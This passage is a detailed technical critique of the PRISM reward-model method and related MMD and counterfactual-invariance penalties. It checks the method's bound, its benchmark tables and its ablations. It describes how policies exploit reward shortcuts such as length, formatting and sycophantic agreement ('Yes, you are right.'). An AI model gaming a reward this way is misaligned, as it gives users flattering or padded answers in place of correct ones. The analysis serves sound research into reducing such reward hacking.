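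The softmax weights may hardly move during training. Ye and colleagues use a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, and with an Adam-type optimiser, each parameter would change by at most roughly that amount per update. With batches of 128 pairs, one pass through the data would take about 6,200 updates, so each softmax parameter could change by about 0.01 in total. If the layer started with equal weights and used the same learning rate as the rest of the network, the weights would finish almost equal. Publishing the final weights would show whether this happened.

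### What the decorrelation penalty does

Only the decorrelation penalty acts directly on the reward's dependence on a shortcut. Before multiplication by $\lambda_2$, each feature adds between 0 and 1 to the penalty, and adds 0 if it is uncorrelated with the scores in the batch. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all the scores. It has to weaken its dependence on the feature relative to everything else that makes the scores vary.

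A simple model illustrates the penalty's strength. Quality and length vary independently across responses, and in the score that best fits the labels, each standard deviation of quality adds 1 and each standard deviation of length adds 0.2. The loss is lowest when the length coefficient is about 0.13 with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, or about 0.15 with $\lambda_2 = 0.06$. In the earlier calculation with $\beta = 0.1$, a coefficient of 0.2 lengthened the optimal policy's responses by 200 tokens. The reduced coefficients would lengthen them by about 130 and 150 tokens, respectively. In this model, the penalty noticeably reduces the length bonus but leaves most of it in place.

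A neural network can reduce the penalty in more ways than by changing one coefficient. The correlation is measured across responses to different prompts, so the network can lower it by adjusting each prompt's baseline score, which changes neither the margins nor the optimal policy.

Small batches make the penalty noisy. If scores and a feature are independent and normally distributed, their squared correlation in a batch of $n$ responses still averages $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.14 for eight responses. In the example above, the true squared correlation before the penalty was only 0.04. If a batch contains one pair, and the two responses differ in both score and feature, the squared correlation is always 1 because a straight line fits any two points exactly, so the penalty would have no effect.

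### Two different kernels

In PRISM's theory, Ye and colleagues start from the Haar-integration kernel, whose value doesn't change when either response becomes longer or changes tone. They approximate it with the random feature map of Mroueh and colleagues. In the loss, they replace that map with the measured shortcut features, such as the character count and the sycophancy rating, so the resulting kernel is not an approximation of the Haar-integration kernel.

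This reverses which differences the kernel responds to. Suppose one answer names Canberra in a single line and another gives the same fact at length. The theoretical kernel treats them as interchangeable if the group includes the edit from one to the other. But if they differ by 1,200 characters, a length kernel with a width of 500 characters gives them a similarity of about 0.003. The length kernel also gives the one-line answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" a similarity of almost exactly 1, although only the first is correct.

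Ye and colleagues connect invariant kernels to the training loss by describing the feature maps as a way to represent shortcut behaviour and measure the distance between responses along it. This reasonably describes the kernel in the loss, but the theorem they cite concerns the distance between orbits, which does not depend on where a response lies on its orbit. If the edits form a group, length and tone are what varies along an orbit, so a kernel that ignores a response's position on its orbit can't measure differences in length and tone.

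PRISM's practical method doesn't need the group. It uses no random templates, sampled group members or thresholds, and it never produces an edited version of a response. The doubts about whether edits to length and tone form a group therefore don't apply to PRISM's loss, and neither do the guarantees for invariant kernels. A loss closer to the theory would build the reward from the invariant kernel or penalise changes in score between versions of the same response.

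### The generalisation bound

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss. Let $\mathcal{E}(r)$ be the expected log-sigmoid loss of a reward $r$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the space of functions that can be built from PRISM's kernel with a norm of at most $C$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$\mathcal{E}(r^*) \le \inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}(r) + \frac{4LC}{\sqrt{N}}\Big(1+\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big) + \lambda_1 LC\Big(\frac{2}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{|G|}}+\frac{2}{n}\Big) + \lambda_2 LC\sqrt{\frac{m\log(N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

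Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the margin, and is 1 for the log-sigmoid loss. $|G|$ is the number of sampled group members, and $n$ sets the number of thresholds in the random feature map. In the theory $m$ is the number of random templates, but in the loss it is the number of shortcut features. Ye and colleagues interpret the bound as a guarantee that the expected loss approaches the best possible value as $|G|$, $n$, the number of templates and the number of training pairs grow.

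Under the proof's definitions, the inequality is true but gives no information about training. The proof defines $r^*$ as the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest expected loss. The left-hand side then equals the first term on the right, and the inequality holds because the remaining terms cannot be negative.

The bound would be more informative if $r^*$ were the reward model that training produces, but that model is a language model with billions of parameters, and nothing in the method restricts it to $\mathcal{F}$. Such a restriction would also be undesirable. The kernel depends only on the features PRISM is meant to suppress, so every function in $\mathcal{F}$ is a sum of separate functions of length, lexical diversity and the other listed features. Even the best function in $\mathcal{F}$ therefore gives the same score to any two responses with the same measured features, including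 when one names Canberra and the other Sydney.

The terms containing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also weaken the bound. Suppose scores range from −1 to 1 ($C = 1$), with 796,000 pairs, six features and $\delta = 0.05$. With both coefficients at zero, the bound allows a loss about 0.012 above that of the best function in $\mathcal{F}$. With both at 0.06, it allows an excess of at least 0.062, even if $|G|$ and $n$ are infinite. For comparison, using length lowers the loss by only 0.020 when the longer response wins 60% of the time. The bound therefore gives no reason to add PRISM's terms to the loss, although they might still help in practice.

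A stronger bound of this type would still not address shortcuts, because $\mathcal{E}$ averages over pairs from the training distribution, where using a shortcut lowers the loss. PRISM's reward model also lacks the invariance that Mroueh and colleagues' guarantee requires, so the support for PRISM is experimental.

### Helpfulness as a shortcut

The most questionable shortcut feature on PRISM's list is helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues don't exempt it from either of the new loss terms, so the loss penalises a reward model whose scores rise with GPT-4o's judgement of how helpful and informative a response is.

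Rated helpfulness is unlikely to count as spurious under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, which holds the other listed features fixed. If two answers to the same question have the same length, lexical diversity, formality, creativity and sycophancy, but one is more helpful, most people would call it the better answer. Rated helpfulness would be spurious only if GPT-4o's ratings contained no information about quality beyond the other five features, which is hard to believe. Creativity raises a similar problem when a user asks for a poem.

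The training mixture includes 115,396 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 37,131 from HelpSteer, in which people rated responses on criteria such as helpfulness and coherence, and 26,874 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares responses on safety and helpfulness. Because the labels on these pairs favor helpfulness, the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to reward it, while the decorrelation penalty works against it.

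At PRISM's settings, the Bradley-Terry loss should mostly outweigh the $\lambda_2$ term. Suppose rated helpfulness and an independent measure of other quality each have a coefficient of 1 in the reward that best fits the labels. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the helpfulness coefficient falls to about 0.8 and the other rises to about 1.1. The reward still depends strongly on helpfulness, but less than the labels justify. A larger $\lambda_2$ would remove more of a shortcut such as length, but also more of the reward's dependence on helpfulness.

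In a related effect, the kernel term gives less extra influence to a pair in which one response is clearly more helpful, because such a pair has a lower $K$ than a pair matched on helpfulness. This kind of weighting makes sense for length, where the aim is to learn from differences that length can't explain, but for helpfulness it shifts training away from the differences that many of the labellers were supposed to judge.

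GPT-4o's ratings of how helpful and informative a response is may themselves favour long, fluent or confident text, and a reward model trained partly on labels from GPT-4 could inherit that preference. Reducing the reward model's correlation with those ratings might therefore remove some of this bias. But the penalty applies to the whole rating, so it affects correct judgements as well as errors. Training the same model with and without the helpfulness feature would show whether including it helps overall, and Ye and colleagues report no such comparison.

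### The case for the design, and its stated limit

Ye and colleagues argue that earlier methods deal with one shortcut at a time, usually length, while PRISM handles any number of shortcuts in a single loss. A developer can combine a character count with a rating from a language model, because both are numbers that fit into the same formula. They also point out that the method doesn't require training several reward models or having people annotate the data for spurious features. This flexibility is a real advantage. It comes mostly from the choice of features and the decorrelation penalty, which would work the same way without the kernel or the group theory.

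Two pairs of responses illustrate the intended result. One prompt asks whether AI developers should prioritise transparency over profitability. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model prefers a long answer that starts with "Absolutely", while PRISM prefers a single sentence that mentions the need to balance other priorities. The other prompt asks why people on benefits shouldn't have children. The ordinary model prefers a long answer that accepts the premise, while PRISM prefers a short refusal to discuss the subject. Both of PRISM's choices match the labels. However, a refusal would probably score low on helpfulness and informativeness, so a reward model that had learned to undervalue helpfulness might make the same choice in the second example.

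The main limitation Ye and colleagues acknowledge is that PRISM relies on prior knowledge of specific shortcuts. They call for research on automatic detection, since new spurious correlations may appear over time. Some known biases are also missing from PRISM's list, which has no feature for expressed confidence or for the style of a particular language model. PRISM can reduce the reward's dependence on these only as far as they overlap with listed features. A developer who discovers another shortcut has to write an extractor for it, run the extractor on the training responses and retrain the reward model.

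## Does PRISM keep its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests?

Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on two public benchmarks and report a higher average than any competing model on each. On one benchmark, PRISM's lead depends on a competitor's overall score that doesn't match the individual scores it is based on. On the other, PRISM does have the highest average, but on the pairs that best reveal a dependence on style, it picks the wrong response slightly more often than the right one, and five of the twelve other models do better.

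### What the benchmarks measure

Lambert and others released RewardBench in March 2024. It measures pair accuracy on 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, so guessing gives 50%. There are four categories:

- Chat has ordinary requests where one response is clearly better.
- Chat Hard has trickier pairs. In many of them, the rejected response is polished but doesn't do what the user asked.
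- Safety tests whether a reward model prefers refusals to dangerous requests, and real answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous.
- Reasoning sets correct code and maths solutions against faulty ones.

RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025, with new prompts and a harder format. On most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The DeBERTa model's 26.4%, mentioned earlier, is therefore close to chance. The new version also added categories for factual accuracy and for following precise instructions. Fein and colleagues used it to check that their own correction for bias didn't reduce accuracy. Ye and colleagues posted their paper four months after RewardBench 2 came out and report no results on it.

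RM-Bench directly tests sensitivity to style. *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses it to evaluate a different reward model, describes the design. Each of about 1,330 prompts has three chosen and three rejected responses, written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every chosen response with every rejected one gives nine pairs per prompt, three at each difficulty level. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the rejected one in Normal pairs, and the simpler style in Hard pairs. For example, a Hard pair could compare a one-line answer that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital with three formatted paragraphs arguing for Sydney.

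A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy at all three levels. One that relied only on style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore measures a style shortcut better than the average does. For example, a model that scores 71% at every level has about the same average as one that scores 91%, 76% and 47%, but the second depends heavily on style. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer.

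Ye and colleagues call both RewardBench and RM-Bench out-of-distribution. RewardBench's prompts and responses differ from PRISM's training data, but its design doesn't ensure that length or tone relates to the label differently than in training, so a reward model could do well on parts of it while still relying on shortcuts. RM-Bench is the more relevant test here because it is designed to break the link between style and correctness.

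### Results on RewardBench

Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on the mixture of eight data sets described earlier, about 796,000 pairs, starting from 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table below shows four of the thirteen models in their RewardBench comparison. GRM is a reward model regularised differently from PRISM. The recalculated average is the mean of the four category scores, which is how the paper defines the overall score.

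| Reward model | Base model | Printed score | Recalculated average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama-3 8B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GRM | Llama-3 8B | 87.0 | 87.0 | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3 8B | 87.8 | 87.8 | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3 70B | 86.3 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

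By the paper's own definition, HelpSteer2 has the highest score in the table, a point above PRISM. Its base model is almost nine times larger than PRISM's, and PRISM has the highest score among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. But HelpSteer2's lead comes from Chat Hard, where it is 12 points ahead, and Chat Hard is the RewardBench category closest to a test of polished wrong answers.

Five of the thirteen printed overall scores are lower than the average of their four category scores. Four of these are for two Bradley-Terry models and for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o used as judges. The table probably mixes two scoring rules. RewardBench's original overall score also counted a fifth group of older test sets at half weight, and scores between 66 and 75 on that group would account for all five discrepancies. The table also appears to list one model twice. The row for RLHFlow, the project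 that assembled PRISM's training data, has the same four category scores as the Bradley-Terry model built on Llama-3 8B, but an overall score of 84.7 instead of 83.6.

That model is the closest in the table to PRISM without its extra loss terms. PRISM's average is 3.1 points higher. It gains 6.7 points on Reasoning, 3.3 on Safety and 3.2 on Chat Hard, and loses 0.7 on Chat. This is the best evidence in the paper that PRISM improves accuracy, but Ye and colleagues don't say whether the two models had the same training pairs and settings. More than half of the gain also comes from Reasoning, which covers code and maths, where it is less obvious that removing a preference for length or flattery should help.

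PRISM's lead over GRM is only 0.8 points, and most of that comes from Safety. On Chat Hard the lead is half a point, or about two of the category's 456 pairs. With a benchmark of this size, the choice of test prompts alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 0.6 points. A gap of 0.8 could easily be chance, though the uncertainty in the difference is hard to calculate without the individual results because both models were tested on the same prompts.

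### Results on RM-Bench

Ye and colleagues compare PRISM with twelve open reward models on RM-Bench. The next table shows the five with the highest reported averages, plus an older URM model with the smallest gap between Easy and Hard scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 71.0 |
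| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 34.4 | 69.0 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 34.9 | 68.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | 80.2 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 67.2 |

PRISM has the best Normal score of all thirteen models. When two responses have the same style, it is the most likely to pick the correct one, so it seems to judge content well. The kernel term could explain this, because it gives slightly more weight to training pairs with matched features, but better training data would have the same effect.

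PRISM scores only 46.9% on Hard, which is below chance and 6.1 points below URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. That difference is hard to attribute to the choice of 1,330 prompts. PRISM has a higher average than URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B mainly because of its score on Easy, where a preference for elaborate answers leads to the right choice. Eight of the twelve other models have a smaller gap between Easy and Hard than PRISM does.

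A simple model of style's effect gives one bonus to a correct answer and another to a more elaborate answer, and treats everything else in the margin as normally distributed noise. Fitting it to the three levels gives PRISM a style bonus about as large as its correctness bonus. The two roughly cancel on Hard, which is why PRISM's accuracy there is close to 50%. The Skywork model's result is almost the same, while for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B the style bonus is about a quarter smaller relative to the correctness bonus.

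Formatting may be part of the problem. PRISM's list of shortcuts includes character count but not Markdown. In two of the three Hard pairs for each prompt, only the wrong answer has Markdown formatting. The third pair compares a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one in plain text, so it is closer to a test of length alone. Separate scores for these pairs would show whether PRISM had removed the preference for length but kept one for formatting.

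### An average that doesn't add up

RM-Bench also reports accuracy in four subject areas. PRISM scores 70.6 on chat, 70.8 on maths, 57.0 on code and 94.1 on safety, an average of 73.1. Its scores on the three difficulty levels average 71.3. The two averages should be equal because both cover the same grid of four subjects and three levels. For each of the other twelve models, they agree to within 0.1, a difference consistent with rounding. The printed average for PRISM is 71.0, which matches neither.

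At least two of PRISM's eight printed figures must therefore be wrong. Correcting one subject or one level could make the subject and level averages agree, but the printed average would still differ from them. If the levels are right and one subject is wrong, that subject's score is about 7 points too high. The error is plausibly in maths, where the other seven Llama-based models in the table score between 57.6 and 62.5. But PRISM's high maths score may be real, since a fifth of its training pairs come from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems.

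If the subject scores are right and the Hard score is wrong, the correct Hard score would be about 52.5. PRISM would then score above chance but just below URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, and the gap between Easy and Hard would still be 38 points. So the main finding about style doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

PRISM leads Skywork by 0.9, 1.2 or 3.0 points, depending on which average is right, and comes first in the table in all three cases. But the standard error of an average on this benchmark is roughly one point, so the printed lead of 0.9 is weak evidence that PRISM is more accurate.

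### Near-zero correlation with the shortcuts

Ye and colleagues also measured how reward correlated with three shortcut features (length, tone and sycophancy) on RM-Bench, both for PRISM and for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same Llama-3.1 base. The Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy, while all three of PRISM's correlations were close to zero.

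The reward has almost no correlation with length on the same benchmark where it often prefers the elaborate answer, which is surprising. One possible explanation is that the correlation mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt are 100 and 300 characters long and score 2 and 3, and the responses to another are 500 and 700 characters long and score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation between length and score across all four responses is exactly zero, but the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts, so a policy optimised against this reward would write the longer answer every time.

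This is a practical concern because the decorrelation penalty in PRISM's training acts on the same kind of mixed correlation. Ye and colleagues don't describe adjusting for the prompt in their analysis. Since RM-Bench has six responses to every prompt, they could calculate the correlation within each prompt and average the results, which would remove the effect of the baselines.

Formatting could also contribute, since a reward might not depend on length and still be higher for Markdown. Large differences in score between prompts, if unrelated to length, would make any correlation with length look smaller than it is within a prompt.

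The results for tone and sycophancy cover only those features as PRISM rates them. The analysis seems to use the same ratings as the training loss. If so, it mostly shows that training reduced what the loss penalised. A different measure of flattery could give a different result. RM-Bench also varies the style and correctness of responses, not the user's beliefs, so unlike Fein and colleagues' test, it doesn't measure whether a reward model would side with a mistaken user.

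Ye and colleagues don't report correlations for the other listed features: lexical diversity, creativity and helpfulness. The helpfulness correlation would be particularly useful, because a value near zero would suggest that the penalty had removed something people want from a reward model.

### Policies trained with PRISM

To see whether a better reward leads to better answers, Ye and colleagues used four reward models to improve Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The four were PRISM, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and two earlier remedies for shortcuts, RRM and ODIN. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges each answer against one from GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 reports a plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the win rate if answer length did not influence the judge.

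They conclude that PRISM produces policies with higher win rates and "moderate response length". The results for the four reward models are in a chart, and the text gives no values, so a reader can't easily check how large the differences are or whether the length-controlled win rate improved as much as the plain one.

Ye and colleagues produced what they call RLHF policies by best-of-N sampling with N = 8. This is mild optimisation, since by the bound given earlier the selected responses are at most about 1.2 from the original model in KL divergence. If lengths within each prompt had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, best-of-8 would add about 28 tokens on average when score and length had a correlation of 0.2, and about 7 when the correlation was 0.05. Even a large difference in length bias between two reward models would then change the average answer by only about 20 tokens, so this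 experiment could miss a shortcut that would matter a great deal under stronger optimisation.

In the second, more demanding experiment, Gemma wrote the responses, each reward model labelled them, and Ye and colleagues trained new policies on the labels with DPO. Using the starting model's own responses is closer to real use than using a fixed set of other models' answers. But the reward models didn't score the policies' new responses during training, so training could not find and reinforce new responses that a reward model overrates.

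Both experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback, which also supplied 43% of PRISM's training pairs. The reward model was therefore scoring answers to the kind of prompt it was trained on. AlpacaEval has different prompts, but it doesn't measure flattery or agreement with false claims. According to the abstract, PRISM reduces policies' dependence on shortcuts, but length is the only shortcut named there that these experiments measure.

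### Missing comparisons

Most of the models in the two tables differ from PRISM in training data as well as in method, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge this for RM-Bench. They suggest that some baselines do well in one subject and badly in others because their data favour that subject. PRISM's results are also uneven. It leads Skywork by 10.2 points in maths, 2.5 in code and 1.1 in chat, but trails it by 1.6 on safety. A data set with many reasoning problems could produce this pattern without any change to the loss.

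At least one baseline score in PRISM's table, the 84.2 for RRM, probably comes from the *RRM* paper, which reports 84.15% accuracy on RewardBench. RRM's model builds on Gemma instead of Llama and compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, so the 3.6-point difference between it and PRISM doesn't show which remedy works better. *RRM* gives a more useful comparison, in which accuracy with the same base model rose from 80.61% before its remedy to 84.15% after.

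PRISM is easy to compare with a baseline on the same data, because it uses ordinary preference pairs and a developer can switch off its extra terms. Comparing Bradley-Terry training with training on numerical ratings is harder, because the two approaches need labels in different formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that no public data set allowed a fair test of the two. The researchers therefore collected new preference labels for responses that already had ratings, so that both kinds of model could be trained on the same responses.

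Ye and colleagues seem to have had such a model. Their correlation analysis uses a Bradley-Terry model with the same Llama-3.1 base, and they must have run it on RM-Bench to get its scores, but the RM-Bench table doesn't include it. Its Hard score would help show how much PRISM reduces the style shortcut. Some models in the table score about 35% on Hard. If the Bradley-Terry model did too, PRISM's 46.9% would be a substantial improvement, though still below chance. If it scored 46%, PRISM would have made almost no difference to the shortcut.

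*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) does make this comparison for another term added to the Bradley-Terry loss. It reports that the term improved results on complex RM-Bench tasks by more than 5% over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A policy trained with the new reward gave 40% shorter responses and scored 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2. These figures are not directly comparable with PRISM's, but they suggest that a regulariser that doesn't use a list of shortcuts may also reduce length and raise accuracy.

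The paper also has no ablation, meaning an experiment that removes parts of a method one at a time. The most important ablation would compare four models trained on the same data: with neither of PRISM's terms, with only the kernel term, with only the decorrelation penalty, and with both. The kernel term changes a pair's influence on training by at most about 10%, so the decorrelation penalty may well account for most of any reduction in shortcuts, in which case developers could leave out the kernel term and lose very little.

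The results also have no error bars. In the required NeurIPS checklist, Ye and colleagues explain, "Our method is deterministic following previous methods." The loss formula is deterministic, but the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the layer that produces the score normally vary from run to run, and GPT-4o may give the same response different ratings on different calls. Even a perfectly repeatable method would have some uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Training three or more models with different random seeds would show whether leads of 0.8 and 0.9 points are larger than the normal variation between runs.

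It is also unclear whether the PRISM results all come from one model. The RewardBench table lists the base model as Llama-3 8B, while the RM-Bench table and the correlation analysis list Llama-3.1-8B. Either a label is wrong, or no single PRISM model has results on both benchmarks.

### Replications

Ye and colleagues posted their paper on 21 October 2025 and have not revised it, so the inconsistent averages remain uncorrected. There is no sign of an independent replication as of October 2026. It is less clear whether any later paper has used PRISM as a baseline, partly because the name is common. For example, *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents an unrelated reward model, the "Probabilistic Reward Model with Inherent Structural Modeling".

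A replication would have to fill in missing details of the method, such as the kernel widths. These choices could noticeably change the results, so a failure to reproduce the published scores would not necessarily mean that the method doesn't work. Testing the original trained PRISM and Bradley-Terry models would avoid this problem. Anyone with access to them could recalculate the RM-Bench averages and measure the correlation with length within each prompt, without any new training.

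## Can a kernel measure of dependence keep a feature out of the reward?

PRISM's decorrelation penalty responds only to straight-line relationships between a feature and the score. Suppose a length feature $s$ is −1 for short responses, 0 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, with all three equally common, and the reward is $r = s^2$. Length completely determines the reward, but the covariance is

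$$\mathbb{E}[s^3] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 0 - 0\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0,$$

so the penalty is zero. A policy could still exploit this reward. If the reward contains the term $0.2s^2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential tilt raises the combined share of short and long responses from 67% to 94%. Some kernel penalties can detect this kind of dependence because they compare whole distributions of scores.

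### MMD and HSIC

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, such as the scores of short responses and the scores of long ones. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms measure similarity within each group, and the last measures similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

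In the example with $r = s^2$, every medium response scores 0 and every short or long one scores 1. With the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD between medium and long responses is $1 + 1 - 2(0.607)$, or 0.787, and between short and long responses it is 0. A penalty that sums the squared MMD over all pairs of groups therefore detects the dependence.

MMD can also detect a difference between score distributions with equal averages. If short responses always score 0 and long ones score −1 or 1 equally often, both average 0, but the squared MMD is 0.355. Optimisation favours high scores, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the tilt multiplies the odds of a long response by 3.8.

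The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence without dividing responses into groups. For $n$ responses, the estimate is $\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$, where $K$ contains the kernel values between scores, $L$ contains those between features, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when responses with similar features tend to have similar scores. *FairSplit* (2026) explains that Gaussian kernels make the true value zero only under independence, while linear kernels reduce HSIC to a sum of squared covariances. PRISM's penalty is essentially the linear version, rescaled. For $r = s^2$, HSIC is 0 with linear kernels and 0.014 with Gaussian kernels of the width used above. For $r = s$, the Gaussian value is 0.089.

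### Counterfactual invariance

Independence is a substitute for a stricter goal, counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor $f$ as counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave the predictor's output the same. That is, $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if the feature had taken the value $z$. A reward with this property would give the one-line Canberra answer the same score as the longer version its author would have written.

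This definition doesn't require edits to form a group, but it refers to texts that nobody has observed. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what an invariant predictor would look like in ordinary data. They found that it must satisfy one of two independence conditions, depending on how the data arose:

- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the feature to the label, the predictor's output must be independent of the feature. This calls for an unconditional penalty, which compares all texts.
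- If the label causes the text, the output must be independent of the feature among texts with the same label. This calls for a conditional penalty, which compares texts within each label.

Text causes the label when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, but the label causes the text when a film critic chooses a star rating and then writes the review. The conditional penalty can also be right when text causes the label, if the label's link with the feature is purely spurious and comes only from data selection.

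The wrong penalty can remove real signal. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films reach that number only if they are excellent. A perfect predictor of ratings will then give horror films higher ratings on average, even if it ignores genre. The unconditional penalty would discourage this difference, but the conditional penalty wouldn't, because it compares horror films only with other films that have the same rating.

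The conditional penalty fails in a different case, where correctness and length are unrelated but labellers like length for its own sake. Suppose they approve 90% of long correct responses, 70% of short correct ones, 50% of long wrong ones and 10% of short wrong ones. Among approved responses, 64% of the long ones are then correct, compared with 88% of the short ones, because labellers rarely approve a short response that is wrong. The conditional penalty would therefore apply even to a reward that depends only on correctness.

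Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on classifiers built from BERT, an early language model. In one test, they added meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon reviews so that the suffix correlated with the star rating. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. When the researchers swapped the suffixes, the best classifier trained with this penalty changed its prediction on 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best one trained with the unconditional penalty. In another test where the label also caused the text, the unconditional penalty made classifiers more sensitive to the feature than using no penalty.

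The right penalty also helped on out-of-distribution data. In one task, classifiers had to predict helpfulness votes without relying on whether a review was positive. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance when the link between sentiment and votes reversed. Classifiers with the unconditional penalty did better on the reversed data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

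### Why independence isn't enough

Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because it constrains the distribution of scores and not the scores of individual responses. Suppose half of the responses at each length are correct. A reward gives short correct responses 1 and short wrong ones 0, but reverses these scores for long responses. Short and long responses have the same distribution of scores, so the unconditional MMD and HSIC are both zero. Yet making a short response long changes its score, even if its correctness stays the same. The Bradley-Terry loss would discourage this reward if the training pairs contained enough long correct answers, but the dependence penalty would not.

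The theory also assumes that the feature is statistically independent of the part of the text it doesn't affect, which may not be true of preference data. If stronger language models write answers that are both longer and more often correct, a reward based only on correctness will still be higher on average for long answers. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method would discard too much information in such a case.

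Full invariance can be too strict as well. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor cannot depend on anything the feature influences, even if that information helps predict the label in every data set. If the feature is length, this rules out any useful information in the extra words.

### An MMD penalty for reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied these ideas to reward models. They sort responses into $M$ bins by a chosen feature, such as length, and add

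$$\lambda\sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

to the Bradley-Terry loss, where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Their causal model assumes that labellers respond to the shortcut directly, so the unconditional penalty follows from it. They also tried a conditional version, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately.

The paper describes the penalty as comparing distributions of the model's internal representation, but its loss formula uses the final scores. If a representation is independent of length, no later layer can recover length from it. A penalty on scores is weaker. Like PRISM's, it also pools different prompts, so the network can sometimes reduce the penalty by changing the prompts' baseline scores.

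In the sycophancy experiment, each prompt contains a user's tentative but correct answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with probability 80% and to the rejected one with probability 20%. They then trained reward models and policies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had already learned to use the phrase, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

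Veitch and colleagues' theory explains why the conditional version did better. The label determined which responses got the phrase, so about 80% of responses with the phrase were chosen, and 20% of those without it. A yes-or-no score that was fully independent of the phrase would be wrong about at least 30% of responses.

But the measure can exaggerate the improvement. If the phrase were equally likely in every response, finding it in all 50 responses 19.8% of the time would mean that it appeared in about 97% of responses, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. Prompts probably differ, so the real reduction could be much larger. The average share of responses with the phrase would show how large it was. The experiment also doesn't test whether a policy would endorse a false belief, because the user's answer was always correct.

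**Length.** Wang and colleagues trained policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using 10, 20 or 30 length bins and several penalty weights. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward, most with an explicit length penalty. Both versions of the MMD penalty gave a better trade-off, but this result appears only in charts, without numbers in the text. Larger weights also made the reward models rank shorter responses higher, which can go too far and create a bias towards brevity.

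**Concepts.** In the third experiment, the policy had to classify reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon as positive or negative. Every positive training example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the results for three concepts in each collection. Bias is the average size of a score that is zero when mentioning the concept doesn't affect the classification.

| Reviews | Bias, ordinary | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional | Accuracy without the concept (%), ordinary | Accuracy, conditional | Accuracy, unconditional |
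|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 69.0 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 74.4 | 60.6 | 87.9 |
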